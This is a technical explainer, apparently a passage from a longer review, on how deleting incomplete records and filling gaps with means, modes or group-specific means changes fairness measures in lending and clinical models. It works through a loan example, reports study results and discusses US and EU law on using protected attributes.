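Part of the increase may come from having fewer training records, since the comparison does not separate that effect from the effect of the skew. The deletion rule also targeted people with poor predicted outcomes, which is harsher than most patterns of missing predictors.

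Goel and colleagues cite a real case of the same problem. Earlier researchers had trained a classifier on records of people whom New York police had stopped and searched, and adjusted it to satisfy equal opportunity. If applied to the city's whole population, it would have targeted 14% to 15% of innocent Black people and up to 20% of innocent White Hispanic people, compared with 11% of innocent White non-Hispanic people.

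An analyst who deletes incomplete records is in a better position than one who never had them. In the loan example, the lender still knows the group and repayment history of all 160 borrowers whose records it deletes.

### Reweighting the remaining records

With that knowledge, the lender can correct for the skew. If only 40% of group B's repayers have complete records, each complete record can represent 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 repayers. This method, called inverse probability weighting, gives each record a weight of one divided by the chance that a record of its kind is complete.

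| | Complete records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 360 | 1.11 | 400 |
| Group A, defaulted | 360 | 1.11 | 400 |
| Group B, repaid | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Group B, defaulted | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |

The weights restore the true repayment rates and group B's 20% share. They also correct the audit, giving an SPD of 20 points and an accuracy gap of 10. But they don't recover the lost information. When estimating an average, group B's 120 weighted records give about as much precision as 107 equally weighted ones.

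Wang and Singh proposed a variant that keeps incomplete records and treats "missing" as its own category. Complete records get the weights above, and each incomplete record gets a weight equal to the share of records that are complete among people with the same group and outcome. In the loan example, an incomplete record of a group B repayer would have a weight of 0.4. Because this variant counts incomplete records on top of fully weighted complete ones, it slightly overestimates group B's repayment rate, at 51.7%.

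To show the problem they wanted to fix, Wang and Singh removed values of one predictor from about 21% of simulated records. Without reweighting, the p%-rule was 0.90 with no missing values, 0.89 under MCAR, 0.75 under MAR and 0.66 under MNAR, while accuracy stayed at about 76%. So keeping the incomplete records did not by itself prevent a disparity.

They then tested reweighting on COMPAS, Adult and simulated data. Under MAR, it improved fairness by 5% to 20% once more than 5% to 10% of records had missing values, and the improvement was larger under MNAR. Reweighting also lowered accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, by less than 4% under MAR. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from about 0.695 to 0.665.

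On COMPAS, the p%-rule after reweighting was about 3% better than with no missing values, so reweighting did more than undo the effect of missing data. Some of the gain may come from the existing method it builds on, which alters feature values to reduce discrimination. Wang and Singh compared results before and after their correction but did not compare it with deletion, so they do not show which leaves smaller disparities.

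When whole records are missing, they proposed duplicating or dropping records until group and outcome are independent. Doing this to the loan data after deletion would give both groups a repayment rate of 47.6%, close to the true rate. But it would also erase any real difference between the groups, whereas inverse probability weights restore the rates in the full file.

### When reweighting fails

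Reweighting needs some complete records from every kind of person. If no low-earning repayer in group B had a complete record, no weight could represent these people. Reweighting also depends on knowing why records are incomplete. If group B's repayers omit their income mainly when it is low, a weight of 2.5 on the remaining repayers would restore the group's repayment rate, but the weighted data would contain too many high earners.

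In practice, analysts have to estimate the weights, and Zhang and Long found that how they do so can matter more than the missing values. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated accuracy gap between men and women in COMPAS. The true weights come from the rule that Zhang and Long used to remove values, which a real analyst would not know.

| Weights | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
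|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| True | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Estimated by logistic regression | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Estimated by support vector machine | 1.4 | 46.5 | 9.6 |

Under MAR, logistic regression removed most of the avoidable error, but it had an advantage because it matched the form of the rule that created the missing values. A support vector machine, another standard classification method, made the estimate useless. Under MNAR, logistic regression barely helped. Even the true weights left an error of 3.8 points, which means much of the error came from lost information that no weighting could replace.

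Weighting did less well on a dataset of gene expression and brain scans from 649 patients. Under MAR, the average error was 0.0038 without weights, 0.0046 with weights from logistic regression and 0.0074 with weights from a random forest. The analyst needs the probability that a record is complete but can observe only whether it is. Zhang and Long suggest that a flexible model may fit these yes-or-no labels too closely, so that its probabilities approach 0 or 1. A probability near 0 produces a very large weight.

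*Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (Du and Wu, 2021) combines reweighting with robust estimation, which aims to limit the damage when assumptions don't hold. But neither reweighting nor robust estimation gives a score to a new applicant whose income is missing.

### Defaults in fairness software

Some fairness software still deletes incomplete records by default. The documentation for the AI Fairness 360 toolkit (AIF360) lists dropping rows with missing values as a standard step in preparing a dataset. The Python package repository PyPI listed version 0.6.1 as the current release in May 2026, and piwheels dates that version to April 2024.

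The documentation for AIF360's *AdultDataset* shows a warning that loading the data removes 3,620 rows (7.4% of the total). The fairness library Responsibly also drops these rows and checks that exactly 45,222 remain. Researchers who use these loaders unchanged therefore measure fairness only among people with complete records. Fairlearn, by contrast, has relaxed its checks on predictors and leaves them to the underlying model, so how missing values are handled depends on the model the user chooses.

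AIF360's users can avoid deleting incomplete rows. The standard loader accepts a custom function that can fill in missing values before it drops those rows. A newer interface, designed to work with the scikit-learn machine learning library, also drops incomplete rows by default, but users can switch this off.

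## What does filling gaps with the mean or the mode do to the data?

Instead of deleting the 160 borrowers whose income is missing, the lender could keep all 1,000 records and fill each gap with the average recorded income. Suppose recorded incomes average 60 (thousand) for the 720 borrowers in group A and 40 for the 120 in group B. The fill value is then

(720 × 60 + 120 × 40) / 840 = 57.1

Every borrower with a missing income gets 57.1, whatever their group. The rest of each record stays the same, so Group B keeps its 20% share of the data and its true repayment rate of 50%, whereas deletion cut these to 14.3% and 33.3%. But the lender has made up 160 incomes, half of them in Group B, which has only a fifth of the borrowers.

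### One fill value for training and use

Developers usually train a model on one part of the data and test it on another. They should calculate the mean from the training part only, then use it to fill gaps in the training data, the test data and new applications. Including test data in the calculation would leak information about that data into training.

Josse, Prost and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* that calculating a new mean for each new batch of data may make the model perform poorly, because it was trained with a different fill value. The approach cannot work for a single new applicant, because there are no other values to average.

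A mismatch can also create a disparity between groups. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, studied values that are MCAR within each group. They proved that changing the imputation method after training can increase the difference between two groups' average errors by at most

K × (m_A × D_A + m_B × D_B)

K is the largest possible error for one person, and m_A and m_B are the shares of records with missing values in groups A and B. D_A and D_B measure, from 0 to 1, how much the change alters each group's filled-in records. The same change therefore matters more for a group with missing values in 40% of its records than for one with missing values in 10%.

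Such mismatches can arise when a developer does not document the mean, or withholds it to protect the privacy of people in the training data. A bank branch that serves mostly group B might then fill gaps with its own mean of 45 instead of the original 57.1. If the model requires an income of 50, every applicant with a missing income fails at this branch, although all of them would pass with the original mean.

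Training on complete records and filling gaps only for new applicants can also produce wrong predictions. In an example from Josse and colleagues, a predictor is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is its square plus noise. A model trained on complete records can learn this relation perfectly. But if someone's value is missing, filling in the mean of 0.5 gives a prediction of 0.25, and the average outcome is 1/3.

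### Variance, correlation and slope

Suppose income is missing for a fraction m of people and the gaps are MCAR. Let X be true income, μ its mean, X* income after filling and Y the outcome. In a large sample the fill value is close to μ, so with M = 1 for a missing value:

X* − μ = (1 − M)(X − μ)

A recorded income keeps its distance from the mean, and a filled-in income has a distance of zero. Because chance alone determines which distances become zero:

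- Var(X*) = (1 − m) × Var(X)
- Cov(X*, Y) = (1 − m) × Cov(X, Y)
- Corr(X*, Y) = √(1 − m) × Corr(X, Y)

If 36% of incomes are missing and the gaps are filled with the mean, the variance of income falls by 36% and a correlation of 0.50 with another variable, Y, falls to 0.40. The slope in a regression of Y on income alone does not change, because it is the covariance divided by the variance and both shrink by the same factor. *Regression with Missing X's* (Little, 1992) gives the exact factor for a sample as the number of recorded values minus one, divided by the number of records minus one. For 840 recorded incomes out of 1,000, the factor is 0.84.

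When income is the only predictor in a linear regression, mean imputation gives exactly the same slope as deletion, whatever caused the gaps. A filled-in income lies at the mean, so its record adds nothing to the covariance or the variance. Mean imputation therefore keeps any error that deletion introduces into the slope. In the loan example, deletion makes group B, the lower-earning group, look less likely to repay, which creates a false link between income and repayment. Mean imputation restores the missing repayers but leaves that slope unchanged.

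Predictions for each group can also be wrong when the slope is correct. *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model* (D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler, 2023) works through an example with gaps that are MAR. The predictor averages 0 in one half of the population and 1 in the other, and the outcome rises by 2 for each unit of the predictor. Values are missing for 25% of the lower half and 50% of the upper half. Filling each gap with the average for the person's own half shrank both the variance and the covariance to 0.7 times their true size and left the slope at 2.

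Filling every gap with the overall recorded mean of 0.4 would also give a slope of 2, with a shrinkage factor of 0.62. But predictions would be 0.4 too high on average for the lower half and 0.4 too low for the upper half.

Standard software treats filled-in values as real observations, so its estimate of the slope's precision is wrong. Little warns that the software overstates precision. In the example from D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues, which has 102 people, it would instead understate precision, because its estimate of the slope's variance would average about 0.029 when the true variance was about 0.020.

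### When the model has other predictors

With more than one predictor, mean imputation can distort slopes even under MCAR. Suppose the outcome depends only on income, with slope b, but the model also includes group membership. Let r be the correlation between income and belonging to group A, and measure both predictors in standard deviations of the complete data. After mean imputation, a linear regression gives:

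- slope for income = b × (1 − r²) / (1 − (1 − m)r²)
- slope for group = b × m × r / (1 − (1 − m)r²)

With r = 0.5 and 40% of incomes missing, the slope for income is 0.88b and the slope for group is 0.24b, although the true slope for group is zero. The model favours group A over group B at the same recorded income because group membership helps to predict the missing incomes. Leaving out the group column might not prevent this, since a related column such as postcode could have the same effect.

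Deletion would get both slopes right on average in this case. Little concludes that mean imputation "cannot be generally recommended" for regression. Adding a missing indicator, a column that records whether the value was absent, does not reliably solve the problem. *Indicator and Stratification Methods for Missing Explanatory Variables in Multiple Linear Regression* (Jones, 1996) found unacceptably large statistical bias in two such methods, while deletion was free of it in many situations.

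Random errors in the predictors have a similar effect. Khani and Liang (2019) showed this for linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* by adding the same amount of noise to everyone's data. Without the group column, the model underestimated outcomes for the group with the higher average and overestimated them for the other. Including the column made the groups' average errors equal, but people who differed only in group then got different predictions. Noise widened the difference in errors in two real datasets where the groups had different distributions, but not in a dataset on law students where the distributions were similar. Mean imputation also hides true values from the model, although it is not random noise.

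### The income gap in the loan example

If the missing incomes match their group's average, the fill value of 57.1 is 2.9 too low for borrowers in group A and 17.1 too high for those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average income | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Average after mean imputation | 59.7 | 46.9 | 12.9 |

The fill value is closer to group A's average because 720 of the 840 recorded incomes come from group A. Group B is also missing a larger share of its incomes, so its average moves much further than group A's.

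However, the missing incomes may not match the group average. Three-quarters of the group B borrowers with missing incomes repaid, and repayers may earn more. If group B's repayers earned 50 on average and its defaulters 35, its recorded incomes would still average 40, but its missing incomes would average 46.3. The overstatement would then be 10.9 instead of 17.1. If group B's borrowers instead left out their income because it was low, the overstatement would be larger than 17.1.

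### A smaller income gap and a larger gap in approvals

Making the groups' recorded incomes more similar does not necessarily make decisions fairer. Suppose incomes in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 24, and repayers and defaulters in the same group have the same income distribution. The lender approves everyone above a minimum income. The table gives the differences between groups (A minus B) in percentage points.

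| Minimum income | SPD, true incomes | SPD, after imputation | Equal opportunity difference, true incomes | Equal opportunity difference, after imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 9 | 32 | −4 |
| 60 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 37 |

With a minimum income of 50, everyone with a missing income passes, which helps group B more because it has more gaps. SPD falls by 23 points. But about 53 of the 80 group B borrowers with a gap pass only because the lender overstated their income.

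If the lender's minimum income is 60, everyone with a missing income fails, including those who earn enough. This excludes 60% of the qualified repayers in group B and 10% of those in group A. Both disparities grow, even though mean imputation narrows the income gap by the same amount as before. In this example, whether mean imputation helps group B depends on whether the fill value is above or below the lender's minimum.

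### Splitting the difference in imputation error

Jeong and colleagues also analysed how accurate the filled-in values are for each group. They used reconstruction error, the average squared distance between filled-in values and the true values they replace. They assumed that values are MCAR within each group, that no other column helps to predict them, and that the analyst uses the single fill value with the smallest overall error. Under these conditions:

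error_B − error_A = (p_A − p_B)(μ_A − μ_B)² + (σ²_B − σ²_A)

Here μ is a group's mean, σ² is its variance, and p is its share of all the missing values. The difference in error therefore depends on how the missing values divide between the groups, how far apart the group means are, and how much people vary within each group. If the groups have the same mean, how the missing values divide between them does not affect the difference in error.

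Jeong and colleagues describe p as reflecting different missing rates, but it also depends on group size. In the loan example, income is missing for 10% of group A and 40% of group B, which is 80 people in each group. Each group's share of the missing incomes is therefore 0.5, and the first term is zero. The best single fill value is 50, which is 10 below the average missing income in group A and 10 above the average in group B.

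Ordinary mean imputation uses 57.1 instead, because the recorded mean weights each group by its share of the recorded values. These shares are 85.7% for group A and 14.3% for group B. Putting them in place of p gives the difference for the value that the lender actually used:

(0.857 − 0.143) × 20² = 285.7

With a variance of 24² = 576 in both groups, the reconstruction error is 584 for group A and 870 for group B. The best single fill value would move towards a group's mean as that group's share of the missing values grew. The recorded mean instead moves away from group B's mean as group B's gaps increase, because fewer of the recorded values come from group B.

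The variance term can hide this. If group B's incomes had a standard deviation of only 15, its reconstruction error would be 519, lower than group A's, but the lender would still overstate group B's missing incomes by 17.1 on average and understate group A's by only 2.9. Comparing average errors as well as squared errors would reveal the difference.

Jeong and colleagues suggest reducing the difference in error by collecting more data from the group with more gaps, or by resampling the training data. If both groups' recorded incomes had equal weight, the fill value would be 50. Jeong and colleagues also suggest using a separate mean for each group when the means differ greatly, though Jeanselme and colleagues found that this can make the filled-in values less accurate for a marginalized group.

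Even accurate imputation may not lead to fair predictions. Jeong and colleagues proved that no imputation method can guarantee accuracy and fairness for every type of model. This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the proof relies on a type of model that ignores the filled-in column, and no imputation method could improve such a model.

### Filling gaps with the most frequent category

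A column such as housing status has no mean, so *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) recommends the mode for categorical columns, including ordered ones. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B own their homes, everyone else rents, and the same 160 borrowers have no recorded housing status. Of the 840 recorded entries, 540 are "owns", so the lender fills every gap with "owns".

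| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of owners | 70% | 30% |
| Share of owners after mode imputation | 73% | 58% |
| Filled-in entries that are wrong | 24 of 80 (30%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |

Most people in group B rent, but after imputation most appear to own their homes. The difference in ownership between the groups shrinks from 40 percentage points to 15. Mode imputation also raises the overall share of owners to 70%, compared with a true share of 62% and a share of 64% among the recorded entries. Mean imputation, by contrast, leaves the recorded average unchanged.

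Mode imputation also weakens the simple regression slope under MCAR. If a share p of people own their homes and a fraction m of entries are missing, the apparent difference in outcomes between owners and renters shrinks by the factor

p / (p + m(1 − p))

With 60% owners and 30% of entries missing, the factor is 0.83. Everyone still listed as a renter really rents, but some of the people now listed as owners are actually renters, so the two categories look more alike.

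Some gaps have no correct category to fill in. Jeong and colleagues examined a US survey of high school students in which the education level of a second caregiver was missing for 35.8% of White and Asian students and 51.0% of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students. They attribute the difference to single-parent families being more common in the second group. If a student has only one caregiver, mode imputation would assign the most common education level to a second caregiver who doesn't exist.

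### What a flexible model can learn from the fill value

A model can predict well from mean-imputed data, although statisticians have long criticized mean imputation for distorting averages, correlations and slopes. Hardly anyone earns exactly the mean, so a flexible model such as a decision tree can learn that an income of 57.1428… means "missing" and predict separately for those people. Josse and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible learning method, mean imputation leads to the best possible predictions if the gaps are MAR and unrelated to the outcome once the predictors are known. *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021) extended the result to gaps that are not MAR.

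In the loan example, a flexible model that uses the group column would find these repayment rates:

| | Income recorded | Income filled with 57.1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 360 of 720 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 50% |
| Group B | 40 of 120 (33%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 50% |

For group B applicants who state their income, this model would predict a 33% chance of repayment on average, the same as after deletion. Keeping the incomplete records corrects group B's overall repayment rate but not the rate among people with recorded incomes. If all new applicants state their income, the predictions for group B are therefore too low.

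A linear model cannot treat one exact income as a special case, so the choice of fill value matters more. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example in which the outcome rises in a straight line with a single predictor, and the predictor's highest values are missing. The best fill value is then the average of the missing values, not of the recorded ones. In their simulations, a more flexible model partly made up for using the wrong value, but it needed many more records. A small group may not have enough records for a model to learn a separate pattern for its gaps.

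After mode imputation, even a flexible model cannot use that column to distinguish real owners from people with missing entries, because both have the same value. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that predictions after mode imputation can be worse than the best possible predictions, even with unlimited data. They also compared mode imputation with treating "missing" as a separate category in 41 real datasets. When they simulated the outcomes, mode imputation lowered average accuracy by 0.027 to 0.057. In the 35 datasets with real outcomes, they found no significant difference, possibly because of limited data or the types of model they used. They did not measure accuracy separately for protected groups.

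## Should each group be given its own mean?

Group-specific mean imputation replaces each missing value with the average recorded for the person's own group. In the loan example, a missing income would be filled in as 60 for a group A borrower and 40 for a group B borrower, instead of 57.1 for both. If each group's missing incomes match its recorded average, this removes the overstatement of 17.1 for group B and restores the true income difference of 20 between the groups.

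Medical researchers often use the method, sometimes specifically to study disparities, as in a study of unequal stroke rates that Jeanselme and colleagues cite. But the advantage of using a group's own mean depends on the assumption that, within each group, whether a value is missing is unrelated to the value itself. That may be true when poor access to care causes haphazard gaps, though it is often false when clinicians choose whom to test.

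### How the error arises

Jeanselme and colleagues compared the two kinds of mean by each group's reconstruction error. They defined the gap as a disadvantaged group's error minus everyone else's, so a positive gap means the filled-in values are less accurate for the disadvantaged group.

If an analyst fills every gap in group g with the same number c, the group's error is:

error = (average missing value − c)² + variance of the missing values

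No choice of c changes the variance term, so only the first term matters for the comparison. With group-specific mean imputation, c is the group's recorded average, and the first term is the square of:

B = average missing value − average recorded value = −ρσ / √(α(1 − α))

Here α is the share of the group's values that are recorded, and σ is the standard deviation of all its values, including the missing ones. ρ is the correlation between a value and an indicator that equals 1 if the value is recorded and 0 if it is missing. The group mean is right on average when ρ is zero, but when ρ is positive, high values are over-represented among the recorded ones, so the group mean is too high for the people whose values are missing.

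For example, with σ = 24, ρ = 0.25 and half the values recorded, the group mean is 12 too high. With the same correlation and 90% recorded, it is 20 too high, although fewer values are missing.

With the overall mean, the first term becomes (B + d)², where d is the group's recorded mean minus the overall recorded mean. If B and d have opposite signs, they partly cancel. The group mean is worse than the overall mean exactly when the signs are opposite and B is more than half the size of d, which happens when the average missing value is closer to the overall mean than to the group mean.

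### A clinic that weighs only underweight patients

Suppose a clinic weighs all eight patients in group A, and their mean weight is 70 kg. It weighs only two of the five patients in group B, chosen because they look underweight, and records 44 and 48 kg. Group B's recorded mean is 46 kg, and the overall recorded mean is (560 + 92) / 10 = 65.2 kg. The table compares this clinic with one that has the same recorded weights but missed three patients because its scale broke.

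| Why three patients have no weight | Their true weights | Error with group mean | Error with overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic weighs only underweight patients | 58, 62, 66 | 267 | 21 |
| Scale broke at random | 42, 46, 50 | 11 | 379 |

In the first clinic, the group mean makes three patients of ordinary weight look underweight. The overall mean is only 3.2 kg too high on average, even though it is calculated mostly from group A's weights. In the second clinic, the group mean is exactly right on average and the overall mean is 19.2 kg too high. An analyst who saw only the recorded weights could not tell the two clinics apart.

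The same problem affects the gap between groups. The next table keeps the lender's recorded incomes fixed and varies only the true average of group B's missing incomes. It assumes that group A's missing incomes average 60 and that missing incomes vary equally within each group.

| Average missing income in group B | Gap in error (B minus A), group means | Gap in error (B minus A), overall mean |
|---|---|---|
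| 30 | 100 | 729 |
| 40 | 0 | 286 |
| 50 | 100 | 43 |
| 60 | 400 | 0 |

Group means leave the smaller gap in the first two rows and the larger gap in the last two. Jeanselme and colleagues worked out the exact conditions under which both methods are less accurate for the disadvantaged group and group means widen the gap, as in the row for 50. Their theorem assumes equal variance among the missing values and covers groups with above-average recorded values, but the same reasoning applies, with the directions reversed, to a lower-earning group. The conditions depend on each group's ρ, which nobody can calculate without the missing values. An analyst therefore needs outside knowledge of why values are missing, such as a clinic's rules for weighing patients.

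### Simulations with a small disadvantaged group

To see how often such reversals occur, Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 100,000 people in a majority group and 1,000 in a disadvantaged group. Two-thirds of each group had a medical condition that raised one of two measurements, a different one in each group. The reported errors fit a design in which the condition raised the second measurement in the majority group and the first in the disadvantaged group, although the paper's text describes the reverse.

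They then deleted half of the second measurement's values among certain people, following the three clinical scenarios:

- Limited access to care: everyone in the small group.
- Guidelines built on another group: people with a first measurement above 0.5.
- Testing on suspicion: people with a second measurement above 0.5.

After filling in the missing values, they trained a logistic regression to detect the condition. They measured its performance with AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. The figures below are for the small group.

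| Scenario | Error, overall mean | Error, group mean | AUC, overall mean | AUC, group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | 0.493 | 0.062 | 0.679 | 0.872 |
| Guidelines | 0.490 | 0.062 | 0.785 | 0.753 |
| Testing on suspicion | 0.020 | 0.370 | 0.641 | 0.650 |

Under limited access, the small group's values were missing haphazardly, and filling them in with the group's own mean worked much better. This difference did not show in the AUC for the whole population, which was 0.995 with either method, because the small group made up only 1% of the population.

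When testing was done on suspicion, the result for reconstruction error reversed. Second measurements above 0.5 were rare in the small group, so its missing values were unusually high for the group and closer to the overall mean. Using group means made the small group's error 18 times larger than the overall mean did. The gap between groups still shrank from 0.313 to 0.045, because the majority's error had been the larger one under the overall mean. A smaller gap can therefore occur even when the disadvantaged group's error rises.

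More accurate filled-in values did not reliably lead to better predictions. In the guidelines scenario, group means cut the small group's imputation error by almost 90%, yet its AUC fell slightly. In the testing-on-suspicion scenario, they raised its imputation error sharply but barely changed its AUC. Neither AUC change was larger than the typical variation between simulated datasets, so the clearest effect on predictions is the benefit of group means in the limited-access scenario.

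Group membership also had mixed effects in multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), which predicts each missing value from the other columns and repeats the process to reflect uncertainty. Adding group to the predictors raised the small group's AUC from 0.651 to 0.795 under limited access but lowered it from 0.652 to 0.630 under testing on suspicion. Missing indicators were also inconsistent, raising the small group's AUC from 0.641 to 0.773 with the overall mean under testing on suspicion but lowering it from 0.795 to 0.694 with group-adjusted MICE under limited access.

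### Intensive care records

Jeanselme and colleagues next used MIMIC III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They selected 36,296 adults who survived at least 24 hours after admission, and took each patient's latest first-day result for each of 67 laboratory tests. The average patient had results for about 41 of these tests. Black, female and publicly insured patients had fewer test orders than other patients, but nearly the same number of different tests.

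A logistic regression predicted who would die within the next seven days. The researchers assumed that a hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. They measured the false negative rate, which here is the share of the patients who died that would not have received priority care. Each comparison used group means from the two groups being compared.

| Patients | Missed, overall mean | Missed, group means |
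|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Non-Black | 36.6% | 35.0% |
| Female | 34.8% | 33.0% |
| Male | 36.7% | 39.4% |
| Publicly insured | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Privately insured | 43.7% | 59.6% |

Filling in missing values with group means instead of the overall mean reversed which ethnic group the model missed more often. The share of patients it missed was 9.5 percentage points lower for Black patients than for others with the overall mean, but 10.8 points higher with group means. Overall AUC was almost identical, at 0.745 and 0.744.

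The reversal is uncertain. When the researchers resampled the test patients, the rate for Black patients had a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points, so neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. The result for insurance is more certain. Using group means widened the insurance gap from 10.1 to 28.6 points, and the standard deviation of each group's rate was about 4 points or less. The privately insured, usually the more advantaged group, were worse off.

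Using group means widened the gap in missed patients in all three comparisons, but two of the groups that the researchers considered marginalized, women and publicly insured patients, did slightly better with them.

AUC within each group hardly changed. For privately insured patients it was 0.753 with the overall mean and 0.755 with group means, even though the model missed many more of those who died when group means were used. This is probably because filling about 26 of 67 test results with group-specific values shifted a whole group's risk scores up or down. Such a shift preserves the ranking within the group but changes how many of its members are in the top 30%.

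Adding missing indicators improved overall prediction, but switching from the overall mean to group means still reversed which ethnic group the model missed more often. With the overall mean, it missed 22.4% of Black patients and 29.9% of other patients. With group means, it missed 45.9% of Black patients and 27.3% of others. MICE produced no such reversal. Adding ethnicity to MICE raised the share of Black patients missed only from 31.4% to 33.6% and left the share of others missed at 37.1%.

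Nobody knows the true values of the missing tests, so the experiment cannot show which mean filled the gaps more accurately. It also used only one type of model. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend that developers try several imputation methods and report how each changes the differences between groups. Developers can do this without knowing the missing values because they know the outcomes. The results can guide the choice of method if the pattern of gaps will stay the same once the model is in use. If data collection is likely to improve, the results instead indicate how uncertain any conclusion about fairness is.

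### Disparate treatment in US law

Jeong and colleagues suggest using separate group means, "assuming it is legal and ethical to do so". Suppose two loan applicants differ only in group, and both leave their income blank. The lender fills in their group's mean, 60 for one and 40 for the other, then approves only the first because the minimum income is 50. In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It is separate from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more.

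The closest precedent is a pension case in which the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Grubbs (1978) explained to actuaries in *Manhart Case Brief Submitted By Society and Academy* that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that women as a class live longer but ruled the practice unlawful because the statute protects individuals, and many women do not live longer than the average man.

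Five years later, in *Arizona v. Norris*, the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a plan that paid women lower monthly benefits than men who had contributed the same amount. Education Week (1983) reprinted Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion.

A group-specific mean also assigns an individual the average of a group. Under the reasoning in *Manhart*, the accuracy of that average would not be a defence. The analogy is limited because neither case involved missing data, and Title VII covers employment, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. The legal risk seems greatest when the lender uses an applicant's group to fill in a missing value when deciding on the application. Using group means only in old training records would avoid this, but missing values would then be filled in differently in training and in use.

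Bhatti and colleagues let two of their imputation methods use the protected attribute. They considered this reasonable because the imputation model does not use the attribute to distinguish between groups when predicting the outcome. That is sensible for an experiment, but it is a weak legal argument for group means. In the loan example, the filled-in value carries group membership into the decision even if the lending model has no group column.

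Public bodies in the US face a further restriction if they use race, even to help a disadvantaged group. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a city's racial quota for construction contracts because a general claim of past discrimination in the industry did not establish a compelling interest. A public hospital that wanted to impute race-specific means as a remedy could also have to provide more specific evidence.

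### Sensitive data in EU law

In the EU, a developer must first establish whether it may process the protected attribute. Data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a.

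The new article also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble notes that bias can arise in these cases too, for example in tools that score applications for public permits. It calls bias detection and correction a substantial public interest, one of the grounds on which data protection law allows the use of special categories of personal data.

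Article 4a, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, permits this use only exceptionally and where "strictly necessary". The EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep that standard, as The National Law Review reported. A developer must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
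- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, with strong security and privacy measures such as pseudonymization.
- Only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

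The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, but Article 4a applies from 2 February 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Article 4a does not mention imputation, but it fits a test in which a developer uses ethnicity to compare error rates under the overall mean and under group means. Using ethnic group means in a live system is harder to justify, because the system would need the ethnicity of every new applicant with a missing value. The developer would have to show that no less intrusive method could correct the bias, and continuous use would be difficult to reconcile with the duty to delete the data. Even where processing the data is permitted, the resulting decisions must still comply with EU anti-discrimination law.

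Sex and age are not special categories, so a developer does not need Article 4a to calculate separate means for women and men or for different age groups. The general data protection rules and anti-discrimination law still apply.

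## What did the study that proposed simple imputation for fairness find?

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed simple imputation for fairness in a 2019 preprint on three datasets, and their 2021 journal article extended the work to six. They started from the finding that disparities between groups tended to be smaller among people with incomplete records. But models trained on data with mean and mode imputation were usually more accurate than models trained after deletion, and usually had larger disparities.

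### Disparities among people with incomplete records

The journal article compares groups by two protected attributes in each of six datasets, for a total of twelve comparisons. Besides Adult and COMPAS, the datasets cover Titanic passengers, 704 adults screened for autism, 690 credit card applications and 4,753 young offenders in Catalonia. The table gives SPD in the recorded outcomes, without any model.

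| Dataset (incomplete rows) | Groups compared | SPD, incomplete rows | SPD, complete rows | SPD, all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (3,620) | White, others | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| | Men, women | 0.112 | 0.199 | 0.195 |
| COMPAS (314) | White, others | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| | Women, men | 0.024 | 0.119 | 0.116 |
| Titanic (number unclear) | First class, others | 0.272 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
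| | Women, men | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.537 |
| Autism screening (95) | White European, others | 0.206 | 0.297 | 0.310 |
| | Women, men | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| Credit cards (27) | White, others | −0.348 | 0.194 | 0.185 |
| | Men, women | 0.179 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Young offenders (157) | Spanish, foreign | −0.003 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| | Women, men | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.146 |

The article gives the number of incomplete Titanic rows as both 26 and 20.3% of 1,309. These figures do not match, so the size of that subset is uncertain.

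SPD was closer to zero among incomplete rows in 10 of the 12 comparisons. It averaged 0.10 among incomplete rows and 0.19 among complete ones, but the 0.10 includes a value of −0.35 for credit cards by ethnicity, which cancels out disparities in the other direction. The averages of the absolute values are 0.16 for incomplete rows and 0.19 for complete ones.

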